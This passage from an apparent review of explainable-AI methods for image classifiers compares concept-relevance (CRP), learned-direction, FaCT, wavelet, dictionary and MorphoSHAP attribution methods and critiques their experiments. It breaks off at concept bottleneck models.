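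In another case, a channel of the older network VGG-16 responded most strongly to thin white lines, such as spiders' webs and whiskers. The photographs in which the channel had the highest relevance mostly showed white lettering instead. Many were watermarked pictures of whistles, mops, screws and safes, and the network had learned to use the watermark as evidence for these classes. The channel also helped the network to recognise pumas by their whiskers, so deleting the channel would have removed useful evidence too.

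To make the common feature easier to see, Achtibat and colleagues crop each photograph to the area that can affect the unit, then black out the parts where the channel's map falls below 40% of its maximum. This helps because people tend to notice the wrong feature. In one set of photographs, a red spot on a bird's head catches the eye, although the channel responds to the stripes on the breast. The researchers admit in a footnote that the spot misled them too.

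The choice of photographs also matters. In a set of only bird photographs, the top pictures for a channel often show the same species and so share many features. When Achtibat and colleagues added ImageNet photographs, they could identify one channel as detecting dots about three pixels wide and another as detecting red spots.

### Colours and patterns in one picture

These two channels were among the five most relevant in one layer when the classifier recognised a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. An ordinary relevance map mainly highlighted the bird's black eye and a red stripe on its head. CRP attributed the relevance on the head to a channel for red spots and one for black eyes, on the body to two channels for dots, and on the wings to one for elongated dots and stripes. The ordinary map did not show that dots were the most relevant feature for this prediction.

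Channels can be ranked for a region of the image by summing each channel's map over that region. For a white stork, the top three channels at the beak were "red spot", "red-orange" and "red", while those at the wing were "parallel lines", "finely lined" and "wooly". For a tabby cat, the top channels at the head included "dark shades" and "gray colored", which describe the fur, while those at the whiskers were "striped", "white lines" and "parallel lines".

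The stork and cat examples each involve two different regions, so they don't show that CRP can separate colour from pattern in the same place. The belly of a great crested flycatcher is a better example because the leading channels there include one for yellow and others for the stripe-like structure of the feathers.

Even so, three channels are a small part of the evidence. In another photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel of a late layer had only 5.8% of the total relevance. To conclude that colour matters more than pattern at the stork's beak, we would have to sort all the channels with relevance there into colour and pattern, then add up the relevance in each group.

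### Switching channels off

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether the relevance values reflect what the network uses by setting channels to zero one after another and measuring the output for the predicted class. They used a VGG-16 and 250 random ImageNet photographs, limited to predictions with a probability above one half. In a late layer with 512 channels, switching off the 14 most relevant ones lowered the output by 85% on average, and switching off 20 lowered it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant channels, the output stayed above 15% of its original value until only about four channels were left.

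This is good evidence that CRP ranks the channels sensibly, but weaker evidence that it assigns them the right amounts of relevance. It took 58 channels to account for 85% of the positive relevance, but switching off only 14 removed 85% of the output. Part of this gap is expected, because channels with negative relevance stay on and lower the score further. Later layers also combine channels, so the effect of removing several need not equal the sum of their relevances. The test can't show whether the pixel maps are right or whether "red spot" is a good name.

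An experiment on skin photographs comes closer to testing what a channel detects. A VGG-16 trained to classify skin lesions had learned to use the colourful plasters in many of the pictures. Achtibat and colleagues copied the activations at a plaster into 160 pictures without one. The average score for a harmless mole rose, and so did the relevance of the channels they had identified as plaster detectors. In 25 pictures with a plaster, they replaced its activations with those of plain skin, and both the score and the relevance fell. The relevance of these channels therefore tracks the plasters they were named after, although the experiment changed all the channels at that location, not just one.

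Channel relevance needs extra care in networks with shortcuts between layers. In a ResNet-34, one layer carried about 52% of the relevance and another only 0.6%, because most of the evidence had bypassed it through a shortcut. Switching off every channel in that bypassed layer left the average confidence above 80%. Even the most relevant channel in such a layer could hardly matter to the prediction.

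### Whether people understand the channel maps

For their human study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16 and ran both on photographs with a black border. One version had learned to use the border as evidence, and cropping the border out lowered its score by 31% on average. Cropping changed the other version's score by less than 2%. The 125 participants, recruited online, each saw 14 explanations from one of five methods and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time.

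| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 64.1% |

The first four methods produce a single heatmap. CRP did much better than any of them, although participants rated it the least clear. They were right more often when the border mattered (89.1%) than when it didn't (72.6%). People who saw Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over many versions of the image, were the most confident in their answers but did hardly better than chance.

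The comparison changes several things at once. The CRP group saw maps for four channels, example photographs and a short label for each channel. A program called MILAN wrote the labels, and the researchers corrected them where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a border, participants could answer without looking at any of the maps. A group that saw the maps and photographs without labels would have shown how much the labels helped. Participants also knew which artefact to look for, which made their task much easier than working out whether a classifier used a bird's colour or its shape.

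### From a channel to a factor

A channel map shows how much relevance a channel has and where, but a factor map also requires us to decide which factor the channel belongs to. This is difficult in the flicker example, because a "red spot" is both a colour and a small shape, and so is a "black eye". If the red-spot channel supplied 2 points at the head, the method gives no rule for dividing them between the columns for colour and fine shape. The hue shift by Nauta and colleagues would help, since we could use it to turn the spot blue and measure how far the channel's activation falls.

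Some channels respond to unrelated things. One in VGG-16 responds to both cars and coarse patterns, so a single name for it would be wrong for some images. Its strongest activations came from brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but its relevance was highest for alligators, limousines and crocodiles, which tend to be grey. It was the second most relevant channel of its layer for one alligator, with 5.1% of the relevance, but only the 27th for an ambulance that activated it strongly. For a single picture, the map can show whether the relevance comes from scaly skin or a car door.

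Limiting the example photographs to one class at a time makes a channel easier to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a channel that contributed most to the classes strawberry, ambulance and hen. The berries, the stripes on the ambulances and the hens' combs and wattles are all red, so colour is a convincing interpretation.

A factor can also be spread over many channels. The stork's beak alone involved three channels for shades of red. Their maps can be added, but the researcher must know which channels belong together, and channels with similar activations do not always belong together. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all respond to buttons and keys. For a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Merging these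 channels into one "button" concept would make the positive and negative values cancel, which would hide how the network distinguishes the two devices.

Many channels don't have an obvious name. Achtibat and colleagues show several such cases. In one, four of the five leading channels for a koala highlight its face, but it isn't clear whether they respond to the fur, the eyes or something else. We could leave these channels in a column for unknown evidence, which would be more honest than forcing them into a factor, but the column could be large.

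### Directions instead of channels

One reply is that a channel is the wrong unit. A network need not represent red in a single channel, and may instead use a particular combination of channels, known as a direction. Several directions span a subspace. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that CRP can combine the relevance of several channels.

The difference can be large. Suppose red raises channels A and B by equal amounts, while a curved edge raises A and lowers B by the same amount. A red patch with a strength of 1.5 and an edge with a strength of 0.5 then give these activations:

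A = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2

B = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

If the score is twice the activation of channel A and does not depend on channel B, it is 4, as in the earlier example. CRP assigns all 4 points to A and none to B. Of these points, the red direction contributed 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the edge direction 2 × 0.5 = 1. Both explanations add up to the full score, but only the split by direction separates the two factors.

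We knew the two directions in advance, but almost any other pair would also divide the 4 points without a remainder, so we can't use conservation to identify the right pair. Methods that search for directions need an additional principle, for example that only a few directions should be active at once, or that their activations should never be negative. These methods also don't name the directions they find.

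### Choosing the names first

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the usual order and choose the names before looking for the directions. For each class, a language model suggests 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures, then measures how well each phrase fits each position in a set of photographs. The method, called language-anchored decomposition, looks for one direction per phrase such that

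activations ≈ *S* × *W*ᵀ

Each row of *S* contains the scores of the phrases at one position, and each column of *W* is the direction for one phrase. Ordinary decompositions learn both tables, and a person then has to name the columns. Here *S* comes from CLIP and the method learns only *W*, while the classifier doesn't change. To explain a new photograph, the method keeps *W* fixed and calculates how much of each direction the classifier's activations contain.

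On 500 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-34 gave the same predictions from the rebuilt activations as from the originals. Akash and colleagues then tested how well adding concepts back in order of importance restored the prediction, and how well removing them in the same order destroyed it. Their method scored 0.973 for restoring and 0.902 for removal, where higher is better. FACE, the strongest method that doesn't name its concepts, scored 0.952 for restoring and 0.939 for removal. When they let their method learn *S* as well, accuracy stayed the same but the removal score dropped sharply, so the phrases affect which directions it finds.

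Phrases such as "green eyes" are much closer to the attributes in the cardinal's table than channel numbers are. But a name chosen in advance can still be wrong. If nearly every electric guitar in the photographs has both a maple neck and frets, the scores for the two phrases rise and fall together, and the method has little basis for separating their directions. It also has no direction for evidence that the language model didn't mention, so it may attribute some of that evidence to the named directions.

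The method has two more problems for measuring colour. It marks a position for CLIP by drawing a small red circle there, which could affect the scores for phrases about red. The percentage it displays for each concept is also a share of the rebuilt activations, not of the class score, so a concept can have a high percentage but little effect on the prediction. The removal test shows that the ranked list of concepts matters as a whole, but not that each percentage measures a concept's relevance.

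Other programs name channels or directions that have already been found. MILAN describes the example photographs in words, while CLIP-Dissect looks for the word whose CLIP similarity to each picture in a set rises and falls with the activation. Akash and colleagues object that such programs describe a unit without testing whether it affects the prediction. CRP can test this because it measures the unit's relevance separately. The names are also often imprecise, as some results from the next method show.

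### FaCT

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build a classifier whose concept contributions add up exactly, so that no modified rules are necessary. Their model, also called FaCT, combines two components. The first is a type of layer called B-cos, which has no constant terms. A B-cos unit with weights *w* of length 1 computes

output = (*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(*B* − 1)

The cosine is 1 if the input *x* points in the same direction as the weights and shrinks as they diverge. For a given image, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit multiplies each input by a fixed amount and adds the results. A stack of such layers does the same, so each input's contribution to the final score can be calculated exactly.

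The second component is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations at each grid position as a combination of a few learned directions. FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 directions per layer, which serve as its concepts, and usually lets only 16 or 32 of them be active at one position. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activations, so the score can't depend on anything that the concepts leave out. If *U*ₖ(*p*) is the activation of concept *k* at position *p* and *W*ₖ(*p*) is the amount by which the later layers multiply it, then

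contribution of concept *k* = sum over *p* of *W*ₖ(*p*) × *U*ₖ(*p*)

score = sum of all concept contributions

The autoencoder has no constant terms in its encoder either, so each concept activation is also an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one example, an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". FaCT can show which pixels activated the concept and, separately, the pixels through which it affected the score.

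This exactness holds only for the rebuilt model, not for an ordinary network already in use. On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the B-cos networks it started from. More importantly, an input's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a B-cos unit with *B* = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 3 and 4 has a cosine of 1 and an output of 5, to which the inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the second input lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08. This drop of 3.92 is larger than the input's contribution of 3.2 because removing it also reduces the weight the unit gives the first input.

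Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The score and accuracy fell faster with this ranking than with rankings from earlier, approximate measures, especially in early layers. In one early layer, deleting a few concepts removed most of the accuracy. These concepts contributed to every decision, so they probably represent something like an average activation rather than a visual property. The ranking still outperformed the others when the researchers kept these concepts in place.

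### How consistent FaCT's concepts are

A useful concept should highlight similar things in different pictures. To measure this without human labels, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use DINOv2, a separate vision network. For each picture, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels that activated the concept, weighting each pixel by its contribution. They then compare these averages across pictures and subtract the result for randomly chosen pixels. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the single channels of a B-cos network. FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than the channels of an ordinary network as explained by CRP.

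This supports the view that directions have clearer meanings than channels, but the measure may underrate colour concepts. DINOv2 is good at matching corresponding parts of objects, such as the muzzles of two dogs. A concept that highlights yellow on buses, lemons and warblers could be a reliable colour detector and still get a low score, because DINOv2 would represent these as three different kinds of object.

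Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate how easy 200 of FaCT's concepts and 60 B-cos channels were to interpret, half from early layers and half from late ones. Each concept came with the ten pictures that activated it most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the B-cos channels in both early and late layers. Their ratings of the late concepts and channels agreed fairly well with the consistency measure, with a rank correlation above 0.4 for 33 of the 38 volunteers.

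Volunteers rated whether FaCT's concepts seemed to have a meaning, and some saw the concepts with pixel maps while others saw them without. For early layers, the maps raised the rating by about half a point out of five. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, presumably because nobody could guess from whole photographs that they shared a curve. However, the researchers illustrate this benefit with concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Concepts chosen for their low ratings will tend to do better with a second group anyway, so the true benefit may be smaller. The volunteers also gave only these ratings and didn't have to predict what the network would do.

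Sharing concepts between classes can help explain a model's mistakes. FaCT classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, and the ordinary maps for the two classes did not show why. The concept contributions showed that both class scores drew on the same four concepts, which the researchers interpret as a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt, and limbs. They named each concept with the best of CLIP-Dissect's top three suggestions, which gave "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". The last two fit the scene but don't describe what the concepts highlight.

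To make a factor map, someone would still have to sort FaCT's thousands of concepts by factor. Some, such as "bright yellow", "curves" and "tiles", would fit under a single factor. "Saint Bernard brown fur" combines a colour, a texture and a dog breed, and its exact contribution can't be divided further. Sorting is easier when a formula defines the components from the start, as in methods that express relevance in terms of waves or wavelets of different sizes.

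## Relevance maps for coarse and fine structure

A photograph is a grid of numbers, so a formula can rewrite it as a sum of simpler pictures, such as a blurred version plus the detail that the blurring removed. The classifier still receives the same input, but a relevance method can attribute the score to these components instead of the pixels. We know what each component contains before examining the network, which is not true of a channel or a learned direction. It is harder to tell whether the components correspond to factors such as shape and texture.

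### A picture with two pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness 4 and 2. Their average is 3, so the picture is the sum of a uniform coarse part and a fine part that holds the contrast:

(4, 2) = (3, 3) + (1, −1)

Suppose also that the score is the first pixel minus the second, which is 2. The relevance of each pixel is its value times its weight in the score (+1 or −1), so the first pixel receives 4 and the second −2. Only the contrast matters, since brightening both pixels equally would leave the score at 2, but this is not clear from the relevance values. Multiplying each part by the same two weights shows it.

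| | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Fine part | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary pixel map | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The fine part contributes the whole score. The coarse and fine maps add up to the ordinary map at every pixel.

The same arithmetic works for a real network if the relevance *R*ᵢ of each pixel equals its value *x*ᵢ times a sensitivity. Dividing *R*ᵢ by *x*ᵢ gives the sensitivity, so a component with the value *b*ᵢ at that pixel receives

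*b*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ

The components add up to *x*ᵢ, so their relevances add up to *R*ᵢ. A component's heatmap can still mislead if the viewer doesn't also see its total. Apart from the ordinary map, the coarse map has the largest single values, 3 and −3, but they cancel.

### Relevance for waves

The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad structure and fast ones for detail. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) uses it to extend LRP, the rule that passes relevance back in proportion to each input's contribution. The method, DFT-LRP, places two layers in front of a trained network, one that converts the signal into waves and one that converts the waves back, so the network's output doesn't change. LRP then needs one more step to get from the signal to the waves, which uses the formula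 above with waves as components. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that applying integrated gradients, another relevance method, directly to the waves is equivalent to adding these layers.

DFT-LRP gives one relevance value per frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues tested it on sounds and heartbeats, not photographs. In an artificial task where the correct answer was known, a network had to detect which of four frequencies a signal contained. DFT-LRP put 94% of the positive relevance on the right frequencies, or 80% when the signal was noisy. The ordinary map spread the relevance almost evenly over time, so it didn't show which frequencies the network had detected.

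However, these values don't show where in the signal each frequency matters. Cutting the signal into windows recovers some of that information, but a short window can't distinguish similar frequencies. In the same task with little noise, the share of relevance on the right frequencies fell from 94% to 80% with windows half as long as the signal, and to 36% with windows a tenth as long. The same trade-off applies to photographs, because a small patch can't contain a long wave.

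The method found false cues that were hard to see in ordinary maps. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on spoken digits after adding noise to every zero. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. The relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. In a heartbeat classifier, the mean of the signal was the most relevant component for 44.3% of the test beats. A cardiologist would look at the shape of the beat, which doesn't depend on the mean.

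### The Wavelet Attribution Method

A wave extends across the whole picture, so it can't be tied to one part of it, such as a bird's head. A wavelet is a short ripple confined to a small area. The simplest is the Haar wavelet, which has the pattern (1, −1). The transform computes averages and differences over small blocks of the picture, then repeats this on the averages. Each round captures details about twice as wide as the last, separately for horizontal, vertical and diagonal structure. A small blurred picture remains at the end. Each wavelet component therefore has a position, a scale and a direction.

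Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, calculate how strongly a class score reacts to the amount *z* of each wavelet in the picture. Their Wavelet Attribution Method has a version that averages this gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and another that uses integrated gradients. The second multiplies the change from a baseline amount *z*₀, usually zero, by the average gradient along the way:

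relevance = (*z* − *z*₀) × average gradient between *z*₀ and *z*

Only these values add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. Kasmi and colleagues state that this requires a smooth wavelet and so excludes the Haar wavelet. The condition seems unnecessary, because converting wavelet coefficients back into pixels is a weighted sum for any wavelet.

The method produces a heatmap for each scale. In a photograph of an elephant, the trunk and ears matter at several scales, which Kasmi and colleagues interpret as fine skin texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges. Adding up the values within each scale shows how much the network relies on that scale. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained networks relied more on coarse scales than an ordinary ResNet did.

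This does not necessarily mean that they use shape better, since strong adversarial training lowered a ResNet50's score in Kim and colleagues' contour test. A network can also favour coarse scales before training. Kasmi and colleagues tested their method by resetting more and more layers to their untrained state. The maps changed, but the integrated-gradients version changed less than the other, which they attribute to even random networks tending to favour coarse structure. A scale profile is therefore more informative when compared with an untrained network's.

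Kasmi and colleagues check the ranking of components with the same kind of test as Akash and colleagues, adding the most important ones to an empty input (insertion) or removing them from the original (deletion). They record the average class probability, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion. For an EfficientNet on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the integrated-gradients version scored 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 for deletion. The best results among four pixel-based methods were 0.364 and 0.113. The combined score for the integrated-gradients version should be insertion minus deletion, or 0.398, but the paper gives 0.370, so at least one of its three figures is wrong. As usual in such tests, the altered inputs are also unfamiliar to the classifier. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that the effect of this may differ between kinds of component, so part of the advantage may come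 from the way the method alters the picture.

### CartoonX

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, ask which wavelets are enough to keep the decision. Their method, CartoonX, gives each wavelet a mask value between 0 and 1, replaces the masked-out content with random noise, and adjusts the mask to minimise

change in the network's output + λ × sum of the mask values

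The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping a wavelet. The noise has the same average and spread as the picture's wavelets at that scale. In the two-pixel example, a good mask keeps the fine part and drops the coarse one, because the score is 2 with or without the coarse part.

CartoonX produces a simplified greyscale picture instead of a heatmap. A large smooth area needs only a few coarse wavelets, while sharp detail needs many fine ones. Detail that remains is therefore probably important, but a blurred area may remain only because it needs so few wavelets. In a photograph of a sports car, CartoonX blurred an SUV and some dogs, so the network could recognise the car without their details. Another network had labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the simplified picture the dog looks like a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associated diapers with babies and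 with this way of holding a baby.

Such a picture shows what is sufficient for the decision, which is different from what is relevant to it. If either a cardinal's crest or its bill would be enough for the decision, CartoonX may keep only one of them, although both raised the score. The method is also slow, taking 45 seconds per picture compared with half a second for integrated gradients.

The same group later tried to remove the ambiguous blurry areas. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShearletX, which adds a penalty for the total brightness that remains in the image. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, elongated ripples at many angles that can describe an edge with fewer components. The results are in colour, and in the examples a frog stays green and a foxhound's head stays brown. Kolek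 and colleagues say that colours can become distorted when they don't matter to the classifier.

Optimised masks can create false evidence. An unconstrained pixel mask for a photograph of a barn produced the edges of a barn that wasn't there. Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlets can't create new edges in an idealised continuous picture. On 500 real photographs, ShearletX created few new edges, but it created somewhat more than the heavily smoothed pixel masks in common use and took about five times as long.

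### DictXAI

Fourier waves and wavelets come from fixed formulas and may not suit the question. DictXAI, the method Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) present in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, lets the user choose the components. It uses a dictionary of small patterns, which may come from a formula, from training on example pictures or from laboratory measurements. The dictionary can contain more patterns than the picture has pixels.

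In the first step, sparse coding, DictXAI looks for a few patterns *d*ⱼ and amounts *α*ⱼ that reproduce the picture *x*. It minimises

½ × ‖*α*₁*d*₁ + *α*₂*d*₂ + … − *x*‖² + λ × (|*α*₁| + |*α*₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises using many patterns. With the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) and λ = 0.2, the second term shrinks the amounts for the picture (4, 2) from 3 and 1 to 2.9 and 0.9, so the copy is (3.8, 2.0).

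A classifier might produce a different output for this copy than for the original, so DictXAI adds the missing part, here (0.2, 0), as one extra component. In the second step, it feeds the complete sum, exactly (4, 2), to the network, which produces its usual output.

The third step divides the score among the patterns and the leftover, and Schnake and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- *Occlusion* subtracts one component from the picture and measures how far the score falls.
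- *Integrated gradients* raises all the amounts gradually from zero and adds up each component's effect on the score.
- *LRP* applies the formula from the two-pixel example to each component.

For the score "first pixel minus second", all three give 0 for the coarse pattern, 1.8 for the fine one and 0.2 for the leftover. In a deep network they can disagree, and occlusion values need not add up to the score. Including the leftover shows how much relevance falls outside the dictionary's patterns. If that share is large, the dictionary has failed to explain the decision.

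The choice of dictionary involves a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and readable explanations. On handwritten digits, Schnake and colleagues compared 800 learned patterns, which look like pen strokes, with about 10,000 Gabor filters, striped patches whose position, size and angle come from a formula. The learned patterns had about half the reconstruction error (0.017 against 0.032). The filters make the explanation easier to read because each one has a known angle and size, while a person has to interpret a learned stroke by eye.

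### A benchmark that needs a map for each component

Schnake and colleagues tested whether the components help remove a false cue. They added a mark to every training picture of the digit 6, trained small CNNs, and used each method to produce a map for every component. They then removed the components whose relevance overlapped most with the mark's known position and trained the networks further on the cleaned pictures. In the final test, the mark appeared equally often on all digits, so a network that still relied on it would make mistakes.

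The table shows the shares of dictionary patterns and of pixels that had to be removed before accuracy peaked, and how far DictXAI's peak accuracy was below that of networks trained on clean images.

| False mark | Patterns removed (DictXAI) | Pixels removed (LRP) | DictXAI's gap to clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
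| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

DFT-LRP, the Wavelet Attribution Method and CartoonX did much worse. For the stripe and the dotted line, they did not improve on the original networks, and removing their components visibly distorted the digits.

This is good evidence that a suitable dictionary can separate a mark from the digit underneath, but weaker evidence about the relevance values, because the researchers supplied the mark's position. The dictionary had also learned its 400 patterns from the marked pictures, so some patterns probably resembled the marks, an advantage that no fixed set of waves or wavelets has. A repeated mark on a small grey digit is also much easier to isolate than the texture of a feather. The paper's main text says the last training stage was training from scratch, but the supplement describes it as fine-tuning.

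A less obvious problem is that the benchmark used different formulas for the maps. For DictXAI, Schnake and colleagues multiply each component by the pixel sensitivities, as in the two-pixel example. For wavelets, they multiply the *original picture* by the wavelet pattern and by the score's sensitivity to that wavelet. For DFT-LRP, they average the two approaches. Applied to the two-pixel picture, the formulas give these maps:

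| Formula for | Coarse map | Fine map |
|---|---|---|
| DictXAI | (3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Wavelets | (0, 0) | (4, −2) |
| DFT-LRP | (1.5, −1.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |

Each pair adds up to the pixel map (4, −2), and the totals are always 0 and 2. The pairs differ only in location, which matters because the benchmark ranks components by location. DictXAI's formula is easier to defend because a component receives relevance only where it has brightness of its own, in proportion to that brightness. Using this formula for all the methods would show how much of DictXAI's lead comes from the dictionary.

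### MorphoSHAP

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) starts from regions that follow the outlines of objects, unlike wavelets and dictionary patterns. It thresholds the image at each grey level, collects the connected areas that are brighter or darker than the threshold, and fills their holes. Any two of the resulting regions are either separate or nested, like a dark eye inside a bright head. MorphoSHAP skips regions that overlap too much with those it has already selected.

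It then sorts the regions into eight size levels by their share of the picture: below 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–30%, 30–40%, 40–50%, and 50% or more. A set of rules or a small neural network classifies each region's geometry as elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. For example, the rules classify a region as elongated if it is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide.

Finally, MorphoSHAP gives each region a Shapley value, which is the region's average effect on the score when it is restored alongside many different combinations of other regions, with the missing regions shown in mid-grey. For example, the output might show that an elongated region of size level 6 contributed +0.41. Because sizes and names mean the same thing in every picture, a researcher can also add up the results for a whole class.

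Nesting complicates these values because restoring the head also restores the eye inside it, so restoring the eye afterwards changes nothing. Suppose the eye alone would restore 4 points and the rest of the head adds none. The eye then has an effect of 4 if it is restored before the head and 0 if it is restored after. Its Shapley value is 2, and the head receives the other 2 points although only the eye mattered. The heatmap also assigns a region's full value to each of its pixels, so the pixel values don't add up to the score, and a large region looks more important than a small one with the same value.

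Prabhakaran and colleagues evaluated MorphoSHAP on five datasets with three networks. On ImageNet, it scored 0.876 for insertion and 0.126 for deletion, compared with 0.847 and 0.144 for the best competitor on each measure. It had the best insertion score on four datasets and the best deletion score on three. However, the scores aren't directly comparable, because each method inserts and deletes its own units. MorphoSHAP uses whole regions, so one step can restore half the picture.

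The size levels may also do more than describe the regions. Reducing their number from eight to four lowered the insertion score from 0.875 to 0.737, which could not happen if the levels were only labels. Yet according to the supplement, MorphoSHAP assigns the levels after it has found the regions and doesn't use them for selection.

In one study, 43 participants saw only the part of a picture that a method had marked as most important. They identified the object 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, an older heatmap method. When they compared full heatmaps, they chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. The study shows that people like MorphoSHAP's explanations, but it doesn't establish whether they are faithful to the classifier.

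The geometric names are not fully reliable either. On 493 traffic signs, whose shapes are set by law, MorphoSHAP found and correctly named 74% with the neural network and 57% with the rules. The summaries for whole classes are less trustworthy. For street signs, rectangles were the leading evidence in 46.2% of cases according to the text, but 10% according to the accompanying table.

Even a correct name only identifies where the evidence is, without showing which property mattered. When MorphoSHAP greys out a cardinal's crest, it removes the red colour, feather texture and outline together, so a value of +2 for a "small triangle" could be due entirely to the colour. To attribute the value to the triangular shape, the method would have to change the outline while keeping the colour and texture. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the method may work less well when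 a prediction depends mainly on fine texture.

### The choice of components

As with directions in a layer, many sets of components can divide the same score with nothing left over. Suppose the score is the value of the first pixel in the two-pixel picture (4, 2). If we split the picture into a uniform part (3, 3) and a contrast (1, −1), the uniform part receives 3 points and the contrast receives 1. But we can also split it into a dimmer uniform part (2, 2) and a bright spot on the left (2, 0), and then each part receives 2 points.

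The type of wavelet is a similar choice. Kasmi and colleagues explain that Haar wavelets bring out sudden transitions, while smoother ones bring out more of the texture. They argue that the importance of a scale at a location doesn't depend on this choice, and report that three types of wavelet gave the same insertion and deletion scores for images to eight decimal places. This is surprising because the wavelets divide the picture differently. Equal scores also don't show that people would draw the same conclusions from the maps. Kolek and colleagues found that CartoonX gave consistent results with every wavelet except Haar, which produced pictures made of large squares. Someone who saw only the Haar version might conclude that the network relied on blocks.

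### Why scale is not shape

One object can occupy several scales, so a coarse map does not necessarily show shape, nor a fine map texture. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) introduced an earlier wavelet method, which hides groups of wavelets and measures how the output changes. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applied it to a detector of rooftop solar panels in aerial photographs. In one picture, the relevance of a panel was spread over three scales, while that of a swimming pool was limited to the scale of details 4 to 8 pixels wide. Both objects have an outline, but neither result measures how much of the relevance was due to it.

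At fine scales, shape and texture overlap. The curved edge of a bill and the barring on a feather can both be three pixels wide, and the same wavelets describe them. They differ in arrangement, because the edge follows one continuous line and the barring repeats. Relevance for individual wavelets doesn't record that arrangement. Patch shuffling moves the tiles but leaves most of the fine components inside them intact.

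What a scale covers depends on how large the bird appears in the picture, as with the tiles in patch shuffling. A profile averaged over many photographs would therefore mix the outlines of distant birds with the fine details of near ones. Measuring scale relative to the size of the bird would fix this, and the labelled part positions in CUB could give a rough estimate of that size.

Coarse components pose a different problem because they contain shading and colour as well as layout. The average red of a cardinal's breast remains after heavy blurring, so a network that relied only on colour could have nearly all its relevance at the coarsest scale. CartoonX and ShearletX can't separate colour from layout, since they use one mask for the red, green and blue values together.

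The problem has a simple solution for colour, at least. A photograph is the sum of its greyscale version and the difference between the two, so the formula from the two-pixel example applies here too. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is red minus green, or 0.7. The pixel's brightness is 0.31, so the greyscale part is (0.31, 0.31, 0.31) and contributes 0. The colour part is (0.49, −0.21, −0.21) and contributes all 0.7 points. Repeating this at every pixel would give a factor map for colour that adds up exactly with the greyscale map. Wavelets could then divide the greyscale part by scale, although fine shape and texture would still share the same components.

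## Whether attribute scores rest on the right part

A concept bottleneck model learns to match labels for attributes that people name before training starts, but it may do so without using the part of the image that the name refers to. The names seem to remove the need to sort wavelets, channels or directions into factors. In the cardinal's table, "red wing" belongs in the wing row and the colour column, and "curved bill" belongs in the bill row and the shape column. If the network can match these labels without using the wing or the bill, the table will show relevance in the wrong cells.

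### How the model learns its attributes

The first half of a concept bottleneck model scores the attributes of an image *x*, and the second half usually adds up these scores with weights learned for each species:

species score = *b* + *w*₁*g*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*g*ₖ(*x*)

Here *b* is a constant for the species. In the usual design, a deep network averages its activations over the whole picture and computes every attribute score from that average, so nothing restricts a score to one part.

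Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two halves. In independent training, the first half learns to predict the attribute labels, and the second half learns to predict the species from the true labels. Sequential training differs only in that the second half learns from the first half's scores. In joint training, both halves learn together and minimise

species loss + λ × sum of the attribute losses

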